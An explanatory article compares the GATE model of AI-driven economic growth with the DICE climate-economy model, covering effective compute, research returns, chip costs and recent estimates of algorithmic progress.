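# Integrated assessment models of AI and economic growth

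## What an integrated assessment model is, and how the climate version was adapted to AI

An integrated assessment model joins a model of the economy to a model of some physical or technical process, so that each affects the other. Economists built the best-known ones to study climate change. Factories and power stations emit carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and warming makes the economy less productive, so economists can't project the economy or the climate without modeling the other. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, define such models as approaches that "integrate knowledge from multiple domains into an internally consistent framework".

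Since 2023, researchers have applied the method to artificial intelligence. In the AI version, the economy pays for computers and research, which produce more capable AI systems. Those systems take over work that people used to do, output grows, and part of the extra output pays for more computers. The main example is the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), which the research group Epoch AI published in March 2025 in the paper *GATE*.

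People want such a model because they disagree widely about how much AI will affect economic growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025) point out in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2 percent to US output over ten years, while others think world output could grow by more than 30 percent every year. They must be assuming different things about what AI can do, how fast it improves or how the economy responds. To use a coupled model, they have to write each assumption down as a number.

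### How the DICE climate model works

William Nordhaus, who shared the 2018 Nobel memorial prize in economics, developed the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy (DICE) around 1990 and has revised it several times since. It is the most widely used climate model of its kind. The US government, among others, has used it to calculate the social cost of carbon, the loss that one extra ton of carbon dioxide causes over all later years, expressed in today's money. The 2023 version treats the world as a single economy with a single good and moves forward in five-year steps.

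In each turn of the model's loop, the economy produces output and emits carbon dioxide, initially about 0.29 tons per thousand dollars of output. Land and oceans absorb some of the gas, but less readily as they fill up. After a century, about 30 percent of a small pulse of emissions is still in the air, compared with 70 percent of a pulse fifty times as large. The carbon dioxide that stays in the air traps heat. Each doubling of its concentration eventually warms the planet by 3 °C, with a delay because the oceans warm slowly. Warming then lowers output through a damage function, an equation that converts temperature into lost production (3.1 percent of output at 3 °C).

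The loss enters the model's central equation, which gives world output Q:

Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Here Ω is the share of output that climate damage destroys, and Λ is the share that the world spends on abatement (cutting emissions). K is capital, L is labour and A is productivity.

An imagined decision maker, the social planner, chooses how much to save and how much to cut emissions over time so as to maximize total welfare over several centuries. Saving less leaves more to consume now and less later, and so does abating less. An extra dollar of consumption adds less to welfare the richer people already are. The cost of abatement rises steeply as emissions are cut further. By the formula in Barrage and Nordhaus's 2023 working paper, halving emissions in 2020 would have cost about 1.8 percent of output, and ending them 11 percent. The planner therefore abates up to the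 point where avoiding one more ton costs as much as the damage that ton would do, as *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* states in its summary of DICE. *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* explains that the planner makes every choice knowing exactly what abatement will cost later and how much harm each degree of warming will do.

If countries keep their present policies, the model projects 3.6 °C of warming by 2100 and annual damage equal to 4.4 percent of output. On the planner's path, emissions in 2050 are 39 percent below the uncontrolled level, compared with 10 percent below it under present policies. Warming in 2100 is then 2.6 °C, and damage that year is 2.3 percent of output. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate the gain at about $120 trillion in present value, slightly less than one year of world output. They call the assumptions behind this path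 highly optimistic because every country has to take part from 2025.

### Process models, growth models and forecasts

DICE is a cost-benefit model. It expresses all costs and benefits in money or welfare and calculates the best balance between them. Most of the scenarios in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, come from a more detailed type, the process model. A process model describes power plants, vehicles, crops and land use sector by sector, and its users typically ask how the world could reach a given temperature target and with which technologies. DICE represents all of that with one cost curve. The two types still draw on each other's results. For example, Barrage and Nordhaus took their price for replacing all fossil fuels, $515 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2050, from a comparison of process models.

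GATE is the same kind of model as DICE. It consists of a small set of aggregate equations and a planner, with no list of occupations or industries and no account of which tasks AI will learn first.

Without its climate component, DICE is the Ramsey model, the standard economic account of how a society divides its income between consumption and investment. A plain growth model like this can show how saving affects income, but unlike an integrated assessment model, it has no physical process that feeds back into the economy. An integrated assessment model also differs from a forecast, because its results show what follows if its assumptions hold. The present-policy run of DICE, for example, is a baseline for comparison that extends the policies of 2023 indefinitely. Epoch AI likewise describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts in the model's documentation, and says they do not represent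 its own view of the future.

### The growth economics behind both models

A production function is a formula that turns inputs into output. DICE and GATE both use the Cobb-Douglas form, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. With the exponents in DICE, doubling capital and labour together doubles output. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by 2^0.3, a gain of about 23 percent, so each extra unit of capital adds less than the one before.

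Next year's capital is this year's capital plus investment, minus what wears out. Each extra machine adds less output than the last, but wear grows in proportion to the number of machines, so eventually all investment goes into replacing old equipment. Saving alone therefore cannot raise income per person forever. In standard theory, income keeps rising because total factor productivity does. This is the A in the equation above, the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. If A rises by 1 percent, the same people with the same machines produce 1 percent more.

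The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input, or one task, can replace another. At zero, inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The Cobb-Douglas production function has an elasticity of one. Below one, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of either limits output. If output depends on two equally important tasks with an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited supply of the first can at most double output while the second stays fixed. GATE uses elasticities below one for the tasks that make up labour, and much of the later argument about AI and growth depends on this number.

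Productivity itself has to come from somewhere. Semi-endogenous growth theory, which Epoch AI takes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, says that it comes from research but that new ideas get harder to find. In symbols, with R for research spending:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−φ) × R^λ

θ is a constant that fits the formula to current data, φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much a rise in research effort helps. If φ and λ both equal one, then a technology that is twice as good needs twice the research spending to go on improving at the same percentage rate. GATE applies this equation to computer chips and to AI software, each with its own numbers, and leaves the rest of the economy out of it.

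Discounting converts future amounts into present ones. At a yearly rate r, a sum due in t years is worth that sum divided by (1 + r)^t today. A hundred dollars due in fifty years is worth about $61 now at 1 percent and less than $9 at 5 percent. In a model with a long time horizon, the choice of rate can affect the results more than anything else. In DICE, the social cost of carbon for 2020 is $485 a ton at a constant rate of 1 percent and $32 at 5 percent, with the same climate equations. An AI model is also sensitive to the rate, but for a different reason, because its planner must give up consumption now for machines that yield benefits later.

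### Training, inference and FLOP

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are very large formulas with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers. Training is the computing that sets those numbers by processing large amounts of data and correcting the system bit by bit. Inference is the computing that runs the finished system whenever it answers a question or carries out a job. The difference matters to economists because training is a fixed cost, while inference costs money each time the system is used. A developer pays for training once and can then run any number of copies, much as a firm pays once to design a drug.

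The unit for both is the FLOP, one floating point operation, such as a single multiplication of two numbers. (A footnote in *GATE* mistakenly defines it as operations per second, but the paper's equations count operations.) The Nvidia H100, Epoch AI's benchmark chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. GATE starts in 2025 with a largest training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra. One H100 running at full speed would take about 1,600 years to do that. People count quantities this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

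### From carbon to computing power

The AI models took their structure from DICE, which has a Ramsey economy, a second system coupled to it, and a planner. They took the economics of automation from growth theory, where Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published an influential analysis of AI and growth in 2018. Nordhaus himself has also written on the subject. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model linked the share of work that AI can do to the computing power behind it, and Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh used a similar link in 2024. In 2025, Epoch AI built on this approach by adding a planner who decides how much to invest and pays extra for building fast. The scenario models of 2026 again leave out the feedback from the economy to AI progress. They take the path of AI progress as given and calculate its effect on the economy.

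GATE has three modules. The AI development module turns money into effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. The money can buy more chips or fund research on better chips or better software. The automation module turns effective compute into work. More training widens the range of tasks that AI can do, and more inference puts more "digital workers" on each task. A digital worker is the amount of computing needed to match one person at that task. The macroeconomic module combines human and digital workers with capital and, optionally, something in fixed supply such as land. The planner then divides the output between consumption and investment, and the loop repeats.

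| Part of the model | DICE | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| What output sets in motion | Carbon emissions | Spending on chips, chip research and software research |
| What builds up | Carbon in the air, then heat | Effective compute and the largest training run (AI development module) |
| How it acts on output | Warming destroys part of output | AI does more tasks, with more digital workers on each (automation module) |
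| The economy | Capital and human labour | Capital, an optional fixed factor, and human and AI labour (macroeconomic module) |
| What the planner chooses | Saving and abatement | Saving, the mix of investments, and the split of computing between training and inference |
| General productivity | Rises along a preset path | Stays constant |

Unlike climate models, GATE's basic version has no equivalent of abatement, because AI does no damage in it and the planner has no reason to limit it. Users can impose a cap on training runs or a tax on hardware from outside the model. The closest thing to a climate constraint is a ceiling on world computing of 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, which Epoch AI derives from the waste heat that chips give off.

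### Where the two models part ways

In DICE, more output causes more emissions and more warming, which slightly reduces output. This feedback is fairly weak, at 4.4 percent of output in 2100 under present policies, so the model's growth path stays close to the one its builders put in. The feedback also partly corrects errors, since overestimated output brings overestimated damage. In GATE, more output buys more computing, which does more work and raises output further. This feedback compounds errors. If the model overstates how much work a given amount of computing can do, it also overstates output, and then the computing that output pays for.

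GATE also includes effects that slow growth, and whether growth takes off depends on how strong they are relative to the feedback loop. Chips get much more expensive when the world tries to build them quickly, research yields less as technology improves, and the tasks AI cannot yet do limit the value of the tasks it can.

The two models also treat growth differently. In DICE, Barrage and Nordhaus set the path of productivity in advance. Under the formula in their working paper, it rises about 1.7 percent a year at first and about 1 percent a year by 2100, whatever the planner does. This is good enough for climate policy because DICE is not used to explain why economies grow. An AI model cannot set growth in advance, because the dispute is about whether the growth rate will change. If its builders assumed an acceleration, the result would only repeat that assumption.

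Epoch AI's model holds general productivity constant, so the acceleration comes from labour. In an ordinary growth model, a society can build machines but not workers, so capital grows faster than the workforce and the returns to capital fall. Once money can buy digital workers, the economy can expand both inputs together, and doubling both doubles output (provided that no fixed factor such as land gets in the way). The model leaves out AI that speeds up research in fields other than chips and AI software, such as medicine or materials. The *GATE* paper acknowledges that this omission may make its estimates too low.

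The evidence behind the two models differs most in their non-economic parts. Barrage and Nordhaus set their climate equations to the centre of the IPCC's range, and their carbon equations closely track the historical record of emissions and concentrations. Physics explains why these relations should hold outside that record, though the simplified equations match full carbon-cycle models poorly for an enormous release of carbon. The AI modules have no comparable support. Epoch AI relies on an estimate of how chip efficiency responds to research, based on graphics-chip data for 2006 to 2022. Its central figure for the training compute that would allow AI to do all tasks is 10^36.5 FLOP, taken from an earlier study that drew on comparisons with the human brain and evolution. That is about eleven orders of magnitude more than the largest training run at the model's start, and Epoch AI allows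 a range from 10^33 to 10^41.

DICE's estimate of the output lost to warming is also uncertain. Barrage and Nordhaus call damages one of the thorniest issues in the field, and an alternative estimate that they test is three times their own. GATE's range of eight orders of magnitude for the computing requirement is far wider, but comparing the two directly somewhat overstates GATE's uncertainty. Because computing grows exponentially, a tenfold increase in the requirement delays the result by years rather than dividing it by ten. At five orders of magnitude a decade, which Epoch AI's documentation takes as the current trend, the whole range corresponds to sixteen years.

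## Effective compute: how spending becomes AI capability

GATE sums up everything that makes AI systems better in one quantity, effective compute, the product of usable computing power and software efficiency:

C = Q̃ × S

Q̃ is the number of operations that the world's AI chips can perform in a year, after a deduction for heat. S measures how much each operation achieves relative to 2025, when S equals 1. If researchers get the same results from half as many operations as in 2025, S rises to 2 and effective compute doubles without any new chips.

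*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the idea of effective compute to a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing it would take to train a system as capable as the human brain. Cotra expected algorithms to improve, and converted that improvement into an equivalent increase in training compute. Davidson's takeoff model and GATE both later adopted the method.

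### Why one number might be enough

The main argument comes from scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and researchers score it by its loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. Loss falls with training compute along a smooth curve. In experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the curve was approximately

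loss = 1.9 + a × (training compute)^(−0.093)

A loss of 1.9 remains no matter how much compute is used, because text is never fully predictable. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the rest of the loss by about 19 percent. A developer who knows this relationship can estimate a larger model's loss before training it.

If a better algorithm reaches the same loss as the old one with, say, half the computing at every scale, economists can represent the improvement by doubling the amount of computing. Measurements suggest that such gains are large. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review from February 2026, lists three estimates in which the computing needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. Epoch AI starts GATE at a slower pace, with S doubling every 16 months, because it expects progress toward automating all work to be slower than progress on narrow benchmarks.

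*GATE* also cites a historical prediction. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the part of the brain that handles vision had about 1.6 million times the processing power of the machines then used for computer vision. At the pace of Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, machines would close that gap in about 40 years. Computer vision was good by 2016, and the paper calls the prediction remarkably accurate. Moravec's record on AI as a whole is less impressive. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

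### How research makes effective compute cheaper

GATE measures hardware efficiency, H, as the FLOP per year that a dollar of hardware provides. An H100 costs about $30,000 and performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so H starts at about 10^18. (A large data centre also needs cooling, power lines, fast connections and staff, so it costs more than its chips.) The price of one unit of effective compute per year is 1/(H × S), so research lowers it by raising H or S.

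Both follow the semi-endogenous growth equation from the previous section, with one extra factor for technological limits:

growth rate of H = θ_H × H^(−φ_H) × R_H^(λ_H) × Λ_H

growth rate of S = θ_S × S^(−φ_S) × R_S^(λ_S) × Λ_S

R is yearly research spending, which starts at $100 billion for hardware and $5 billion for software. The exponent λ is 0.14 in both equations, so doubling the research budget raises the growth rate by only about 10 percent. For hardware efficiency, this would raise the initial improvement from 27.5 percent a year to about 30 percent. Epoch AI chose such a low value partly because researchers get in each other's way and partly because extra spending raises the prices of research inputs.

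Since φ makes each further gain harder, H can keep growing at a constant rate only if R^λ grows at the same rate as H^φ. Far from the technological limits, research spending that grows by 1 percent a year therefore supports efficiency growth of λ/φ percent a year. This ratio is the returns to research, which Epoch AI's documentation lists as 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software.

The *GATE* paper uses different values for φ. Its appendix divides 0.4, an estimate of λ for human research effort, by the same returns, which gives 0.077 for hardware and 0.32 for software. But the model's λ is 0.14, because its input is money. With those exponents, a 1 percent increase in spending supports only a 1.8 percent increase in hardware efficiency and a 0.44 percent increase in software efficiency. If software becomes a hundred times better while research spending stays the same, and we ignore the limits,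 the paper's exponent cuts the growth rate of S to 23 percent of its starting value, while the exponent implied by the documentation cuts it to 60 percent. Whether returns are above or below one matters even more once AI does the research itself.

The factor Λ brings progress to a stop at a ceiling:

Λ_H = (log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H(0))

The factor Λ equals 1 at the start and falls by the same amount with each tenfold improvement. The ceiling for hardware is 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar, five orders of magnitude above the start, so Λ_H is 0.8 after one tenfold improvement and 0.4 after three. The ceiling for software is four orders of magnitude above the start, so the first tenfold gain reduces its growth rate by a quarter, in addition to the effect of φ.

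Epoch AI derives the hardware ceiling from energy. Current types of chips could at best perform about 5 × 10^15 low-precision operations per joule. If electricity eventually costs one cent per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^8 joules, enough for roughly 10^24 operations. Dividing this by a chip's assumed life of ten years gives 10^23 operations per dollar per year.

The software ceiling has much weaker support. A rough calculation for image recognition suggests that software could improve by ten orders of magnitude, and comparing Cotra's training requirement with the computing a human brain does in its first 30 years suggests twelve. Epoch AI uses four as its default, reasoning that algorithms have improved by about four orders of magnitude since 2014 and could plausibly do so again, but it considers anything from two to twelve possible. Together, the two default ceilings allow the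 price of effective compute to fall by a factor of a billion at most, and any further growth in effective compute has to come from buying more chips.

### Old chips, new chips and heat

The stock of computing hardware, Q, grows through purchases and shrinks through wear:

yearly change in Q = computing bought − 0.3 × Q

In GATE, the stock of AI chips depreciates by 30 percent a year, compared with 6.5 percent for ordinary capital. The chip rate comes from the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose 18,688 graphics chips lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. At that rate, if the world stopped buying AI chips, about a third of the stock would be left after three years.

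Better software improves every chip already installed, because operators can load a new program onto an old machine. A better chip design does nothing for the chips in last year's data centres. It only increases what the next dollar buys. For example, take a stock of 100 units, of which 30 wear out during the year, and a budget that buys 50 new units at the old efficiency. Without any progress, the year ends with 120 units. If hardware efficiency doubles before the purchase, the same budget buys 100 units and the total is 170. If software efficiency doubles instead, all 120 remaining units count twice, which makes 240. The equation for effective compute has a separate term for each effect:

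yearly change in C = (growth rate of S) × C − 0.3 × C + (computing bought) × S

The first term applies to the whole stock, while hardware efficiency appears only in the last term, as part of the amount of computing that the budget buys. Rapid wear reduces this difference somewhat, because operators replace most old chips within a few years.

The equation holds as long as waste heat is not a problem. To keep total computing below the heat ceiling of 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, C_L, GATE converts the physical stock Q into the usable amount

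Q̃ = Q / (1 + Q/C_L)

The usable share of Q falls from 91 percent when Q is a tenth of the ceiling to half when Q equals the ceiling, and further building adds less and less. The ceiling assumes that computing may use energy equal to 1 percent of what the Earth radiates in a year, and that chips have reached their best possible efficiency. Less efficient chips would give off the same heat while doing far less computation. But GATE starts with about 10^28 FLOP a year for running AI, ten orders of magnitude below the ceiling, so the limit matters only late in a simulation.

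### The price of building quickly

Someone who buys a few chips pays the list price. If the whole world tries to double its stock in a year, it runs out of factories, and also of the lithography machines and specialised chemicals that factories need. GATE represents this with adjustment costs. Let x be the computing added in a year as a share of the existing stock. The average price, as a multiple of what the same computing would cost without frictions, is then

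((1 + a×x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x)

with a timescale a of 2 years and an exponent χ of 4. Adding half the stock makes a×x equal to 1, so the multiple is (2^4 − 1)/4, or 3.75. Adding the whole stock again makes a×x equal to 2, and the multiple is (3^4 − 1)/8, or 10.

| Computing added in a year, as a share of the stock | Average price multiple | Price multiple for the last unit | Average price multiple for ordinary capital |
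|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4.1 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 10 | 27 | 1.5 |
| 300% | 100 | 343 | 2.5 |

The planner in GATE therefore gains a lot by spreading purchases over several years. Even when the world buys only enough chips to replace those that wear out (the 30 percent row), it pays more than twice the frictionless price.

Some evidence for the timescale comes from a sample of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production. The exponent is more of a judgment. Models of ordinary capital usually use 2, but Epoch AI allows values from 3 to 5 because it assumes that the supply chain for AI chips is harder to expand. With an exponent of 3, doubling the stock would cost 4.3 times the frictionless price, and with an exponent of 5 it would cost 24 times that price.

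The formula depends on added FLOP rather than on added factories or chips. If engineers double a chip's performance and factories make the same number of chips as before, GATE still includes the cost of a faster expansion, even though no one had to build anything new. Rapid hardware progress is therefore less valuable in the model than it probably would be in practice.

### Training against inference

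Society can use its effective compute to train better systems or to run the ones it has. GATE treats all training as one continuous run, so the size of the largest run, C_T, grows each year by the compute the planner allocates to training. Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but the two approaches give similar sizes for the largest run as long as training compute grows fast. If it quadruples every year, the latest year accounts for three quarters of the cumulative total.

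A developer can also get more out of a given model by letting it work longer. A chess program that searches more moves plays better, and a language model can produce many solutions to a problem and pick the best. GATE expresses this as

capability = C_T × ι^(1/m)

Here ι (iota) is the inference multiplier, the factor by which users increase the compute used on a task. The slope m is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that replace one order of magnitude of training compute. In the paper's example, the training run uses 10^30 FLOP, the multiplier is 100 and the slope is 2. Since 100^(1/2) is 10, the system can do whatever a model trained with 10^31 FLOP could do with no extra inference compute.

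The planner pays the hundredfold running cost only on tasks that need it, not on those within reach of the 10^30 model. A task that needs a 10^31 model costs 100 times its minimum to run, but this penalty shrinks as the largest training run grows.

Whether a larger training run or more inference uses less compute overall depends on how much work the model will do. Suppose that one H100 running the larger model does one person's work on some task, while the smaller model needs a hundred H100s to do the same work. The larger training run takes an extra 9 × 10^30 FLOP once, and the savings on inference make up for this after about three million worker-years of use. Training the larger model therefore saves compute on a task that occupies a large part of the workforce, but not on one that only a few thousand people do. The larger model can also do tasks that the smaller one can't, which this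 comparison leaves out.

Some tasks are too hard for a model however long it runs. Epoch AI limits the multiplier on inference compute to 10^5, based on its earlier study in which inference could replace some training over a range of two to six orders of magnitude, depending on the task. With a slope of 2, the maximum multiplier adds 2.5 orders of magnitude to capability. A training run of 10^34 FLOP is therefore enough to meet the default requirement for automating all tasks, 10^36.5 FLOP, though the hardest tasks then need up to 100,000 times their minimum inference compute.

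### Does software efficiency exist apart from scale?

Multiplying Q̃ by S makes sense only if a better algorithm helps small and large training runs by the same factor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates software progress from test scores, shows what is at stake with a simple line:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

If progress raises b, the line moves up and the compute saving is the same for runs of every size, whereas if it raises k, the line gets steeper and larger runs save more. The paper assumes in its main estimate that only b changes and leaves the direct test to later work.

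Gundlach and colleagues ran a test of this kind on language models, training small models with and without the main recent improvements and measuring how much computing each saved. Most saved less than half of the computing. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to a new architecture, made training 7.9 times as efficient at small scale, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. An earlier, widely used estimate of the gain from 2012 to 2023 was 22,000 times.

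Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The biggest change of the period was the switch from the LSTM, a network design from the 1990s, to the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this trend to the largest compute budgets of 2023 and estimate that the Transformer is 352 times as efficient at that scale. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, which also matters more at large scale, contributes another factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times, and these two changes make up 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

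The extrapolation goes far beyond the largest models tested, which had 29 million parameters, so modest errors in the slope of the LSTM curve would change the result a lot. The experiments may also not have used the best settings for LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale up. The basic finding, that the advantage grew with scale, comes directly from the experiments and does not depend on the extrapolation.

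The dependence of efficiency gains on scale causes two problems for GATE, which Gundlach and colleagues name as one of the forecasts that assume smooth gains regardless of scale. The first concerns the starting growth rate of S. They show that a series of increasingly large models of the newest type improves by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with standard Transformers. GATE defines S relative to 2025 software but takes its growth rate from comparisons with much older software, so part of that growth may only reflect larger training runs.

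The other problem is that S in GATE depends on research spending, not compute. If software gains need scale, anything that limits training runs, such as a chip shortage or a legal cap, also slows software progress, and GATE would understate the effect of that limit. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in compute also produces algorithmic progress, so AI cannot take off through software alone.

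### Data, serial steps and new abilities

Effective compute also leaves out the quantity and cost of data, though Epoch AI counts better data as part of software efficiency. Epoch AI acknowledges in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that most software progress may have come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) directly compared the gains from model design and data at small scale. For model design, they tested the changes between GPT-2 in 2019 and the later open model OLMo-2. For data, they tested the move from a small collection of web pages popular on Reddit to much larger and better filtered collections. Data accounted for most of the gain, though they call it naive to conclude from this that the work on models mattered little.

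In GATE, it makes little difference whether S rises through algorithms or through filtering, as long as spending keeps buying improvements at the same rate. The *GATE* paper acknowledges that its timelines could be too short if the data run out, especially for physical work, where someone has to collect examples with real machines. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which might take decades to gather. It finds shortages that would slow an acceleration, but none strong enough to stop it.

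Another omission is the time training takes. Training proceeds in steps, and each step starts from the result of the previous one. Adding chips lets a developer process more examples per step, but the steps must still run in sequence, and the chips have to exchange results at each one. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that with H100 chips and current methods, these exchanges start to waste capacity in training runs above 10^28 FLOP, and delays make runs beyond 10^31 FLOP infeasible.

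This limit applies to physical operations, while GATE's requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP is in effective ones. If software efficiency gains reach their ceiling of 10^4 and users scale up inference as far as possible, a physical training run of about 10^30 FLOP is enough. That is below the limit but in the range where training becomes inefficient, and with less software progress the required run would reach the limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also expect that new hardware and training methods could move the limits.

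The hardest omission to repair is the difference between reducing the compute needed for existing abilities and creating new ones. With distillation, for example, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. The small model does similar work with much less compute, but it doesn't extend what the best systems can do. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that between 2023 and 2025 the training compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, compared with the standard figure of 3 for earlier years. The gap is partly because the new estimate covers a different period and includes training after the initial phase. Still, someone who used 60 as the growth factor of S would probably predict new abilities far too early.

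Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, gained about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute would have brought, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. They also cost much more to run. In GATE's terms, the discovery made inference more productive, but GATE keeps the slope and the largest multiplier fixed for the whole simulation, so it cannot represent another discovery of that kind.

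### Epoch AI's defence

The *GATE* paper lists most of these objections itself, including the dependence on scale, but defends the concept as a useful approximation. Its main claim is that few other factors predict AI progress as well as compute adjusted for software. It also says that AI companies use the concept in planning, citing Anthropic's 2023 safety policy. On separating cheaper computing from new abilities, Epoch AI argues that nobody understands the relation between the two well enough to model it.

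A second index would need its own growth equation, and there are hardly any data from which to estimate one. Scaling curves have held over many orders of magnitude, which is good evidence that they will hold over the next few. It is weaker evidence that they will hold over the eleven between GATE's starting point and full automation. AI companies' use of effective compute adds little, since they plan only one or two model generations ahead. In its documentation, Epoch AI recommends GATE for studying qualitative patterns and describes its quantitative predictions as substantially less reliable.

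## What machine learning trends supply, and how well they are measured

GATE's AI development module needs starting values and growth rates, most of which come from measurements of the AI industry. Epoch AI chose the defaults for a simulation that begins in January 2025, so almost two years of newer data now exist to compare them with.

| Input | GATE default (range) | Where the default comes from | Best figure for late 2026 |
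|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 5 × 10^25 FLOP (2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26) | Estimate for Gemini Ultra | Under 10^26 for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, unknown for the whole industry |
| Growth of software efficiency | 70 percent a year (1.7-fold) | Past trends, marked down | About sixfold a year (1 to 50) |
| Growth of hardware efficiency | 27.5 percent a year | Past chip prices and speeds | About 26 percent a year |
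| World stock of AI computing | 10^28 FLOP a year (10^27 to 10^29) | Chip counts, divided by ten | About 10^30 FLOP a year at full speed |
| Spending on computing | $200 billion a year ($50 billion to $800 billion) | AI companies' spending in 2024 | About $500 billion a year, calculated from chip counts |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | Computer chess and computer vision | Still 1.25, perhaps a little high |
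| Returns to hardware research | 5.2 (4.3 to 7.1) | Graphics chips, 2006 to 2022 | Still 5.2 |

### The largest training run

AI companies rarely publish how much compute they use to train a model, so outsiders have to infer it. Epoch AI estimated Gemini Ultra's training compute in two ways. One used the model's scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and the amount of compute that models with such scores usually need. The other used details of the hardware Google trained it on. Even so, GATE allows a tenfold range for the compute used in a training run that had already taken place.

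In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's Claude models have typically been too high. Most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), adds that this total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. A reply to the post notes that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

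The hardware would have allowed much larger training runs. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and in June 2025 it was equivalent to 300,000 H100s. At 40 percent of full speed, a data centre of that size performs about 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. The size of the largest run therefore depends on how companies choose to use their chips as well as on how many they have. In GATE, the planner makes that choice, and only the starting value comes from data. An error of a factor of four in the starting value is small compared with the eleven orders of magnitude between it and full automation.

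### Software efficiency from test scores

Errors in training compute matter more for estimates of software progress, which depend on comparing what models can do with the compute that went into them. The comparison also needs a long record of ability, and no single benchmark provides one, because new models soon get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fits

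score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. On this scale GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models have gained 0.55 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

Some of that gain comes from larger training runs, and it's hard to tell how much, because compute and algorithms improved over the same years. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, looked for families of models that a developer had trained in several sizes with the same methods and data. Within such a family, only compute can explain the differences. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models each. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm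 of training compute. After they subtracted the effect of compute, frontier models still gained 0.297 points a year. The yearly saving in compute is then

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The central estimate of sixfold progress depends on slopes fitted to only twelve models. The first LLaMA family gives a fivefold saving, LLaMA 2 fourfold and LLaMA 3.1 twentyfold, and their confidence intervals together span 1 to 50. The researchers distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but see no strong reason to exclude it. The central estimate rises to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40, if they count the models with the best algorithms at each date rather than the most capable models.

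The interval for capability itself is much narrower, but capability points must be converted to effective compute before they can be used in GATE, and the conversion makes the estimate uncertain again. A gain of 0.55 points a year corresponds to 26-fold growth in effective compute at the average slope, about 16-fold at LLaMA 2's slope and nearly 100-fold at LLaMA 3.1's.

GATE's default of 1.7-fold a year is near the bottom of the range and below the trend that the *GATE* paper cites for language models and computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5-fold. MIRI's estimate of 16- to 60-fold is at the high end. It comes from a line through the models that reached a given ability with the least compute. One commenter on MIRI's post thinks this estimate is too high, because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and test questions leak into training data over time.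 The commenter also thinks the older figure of threefold is too low.

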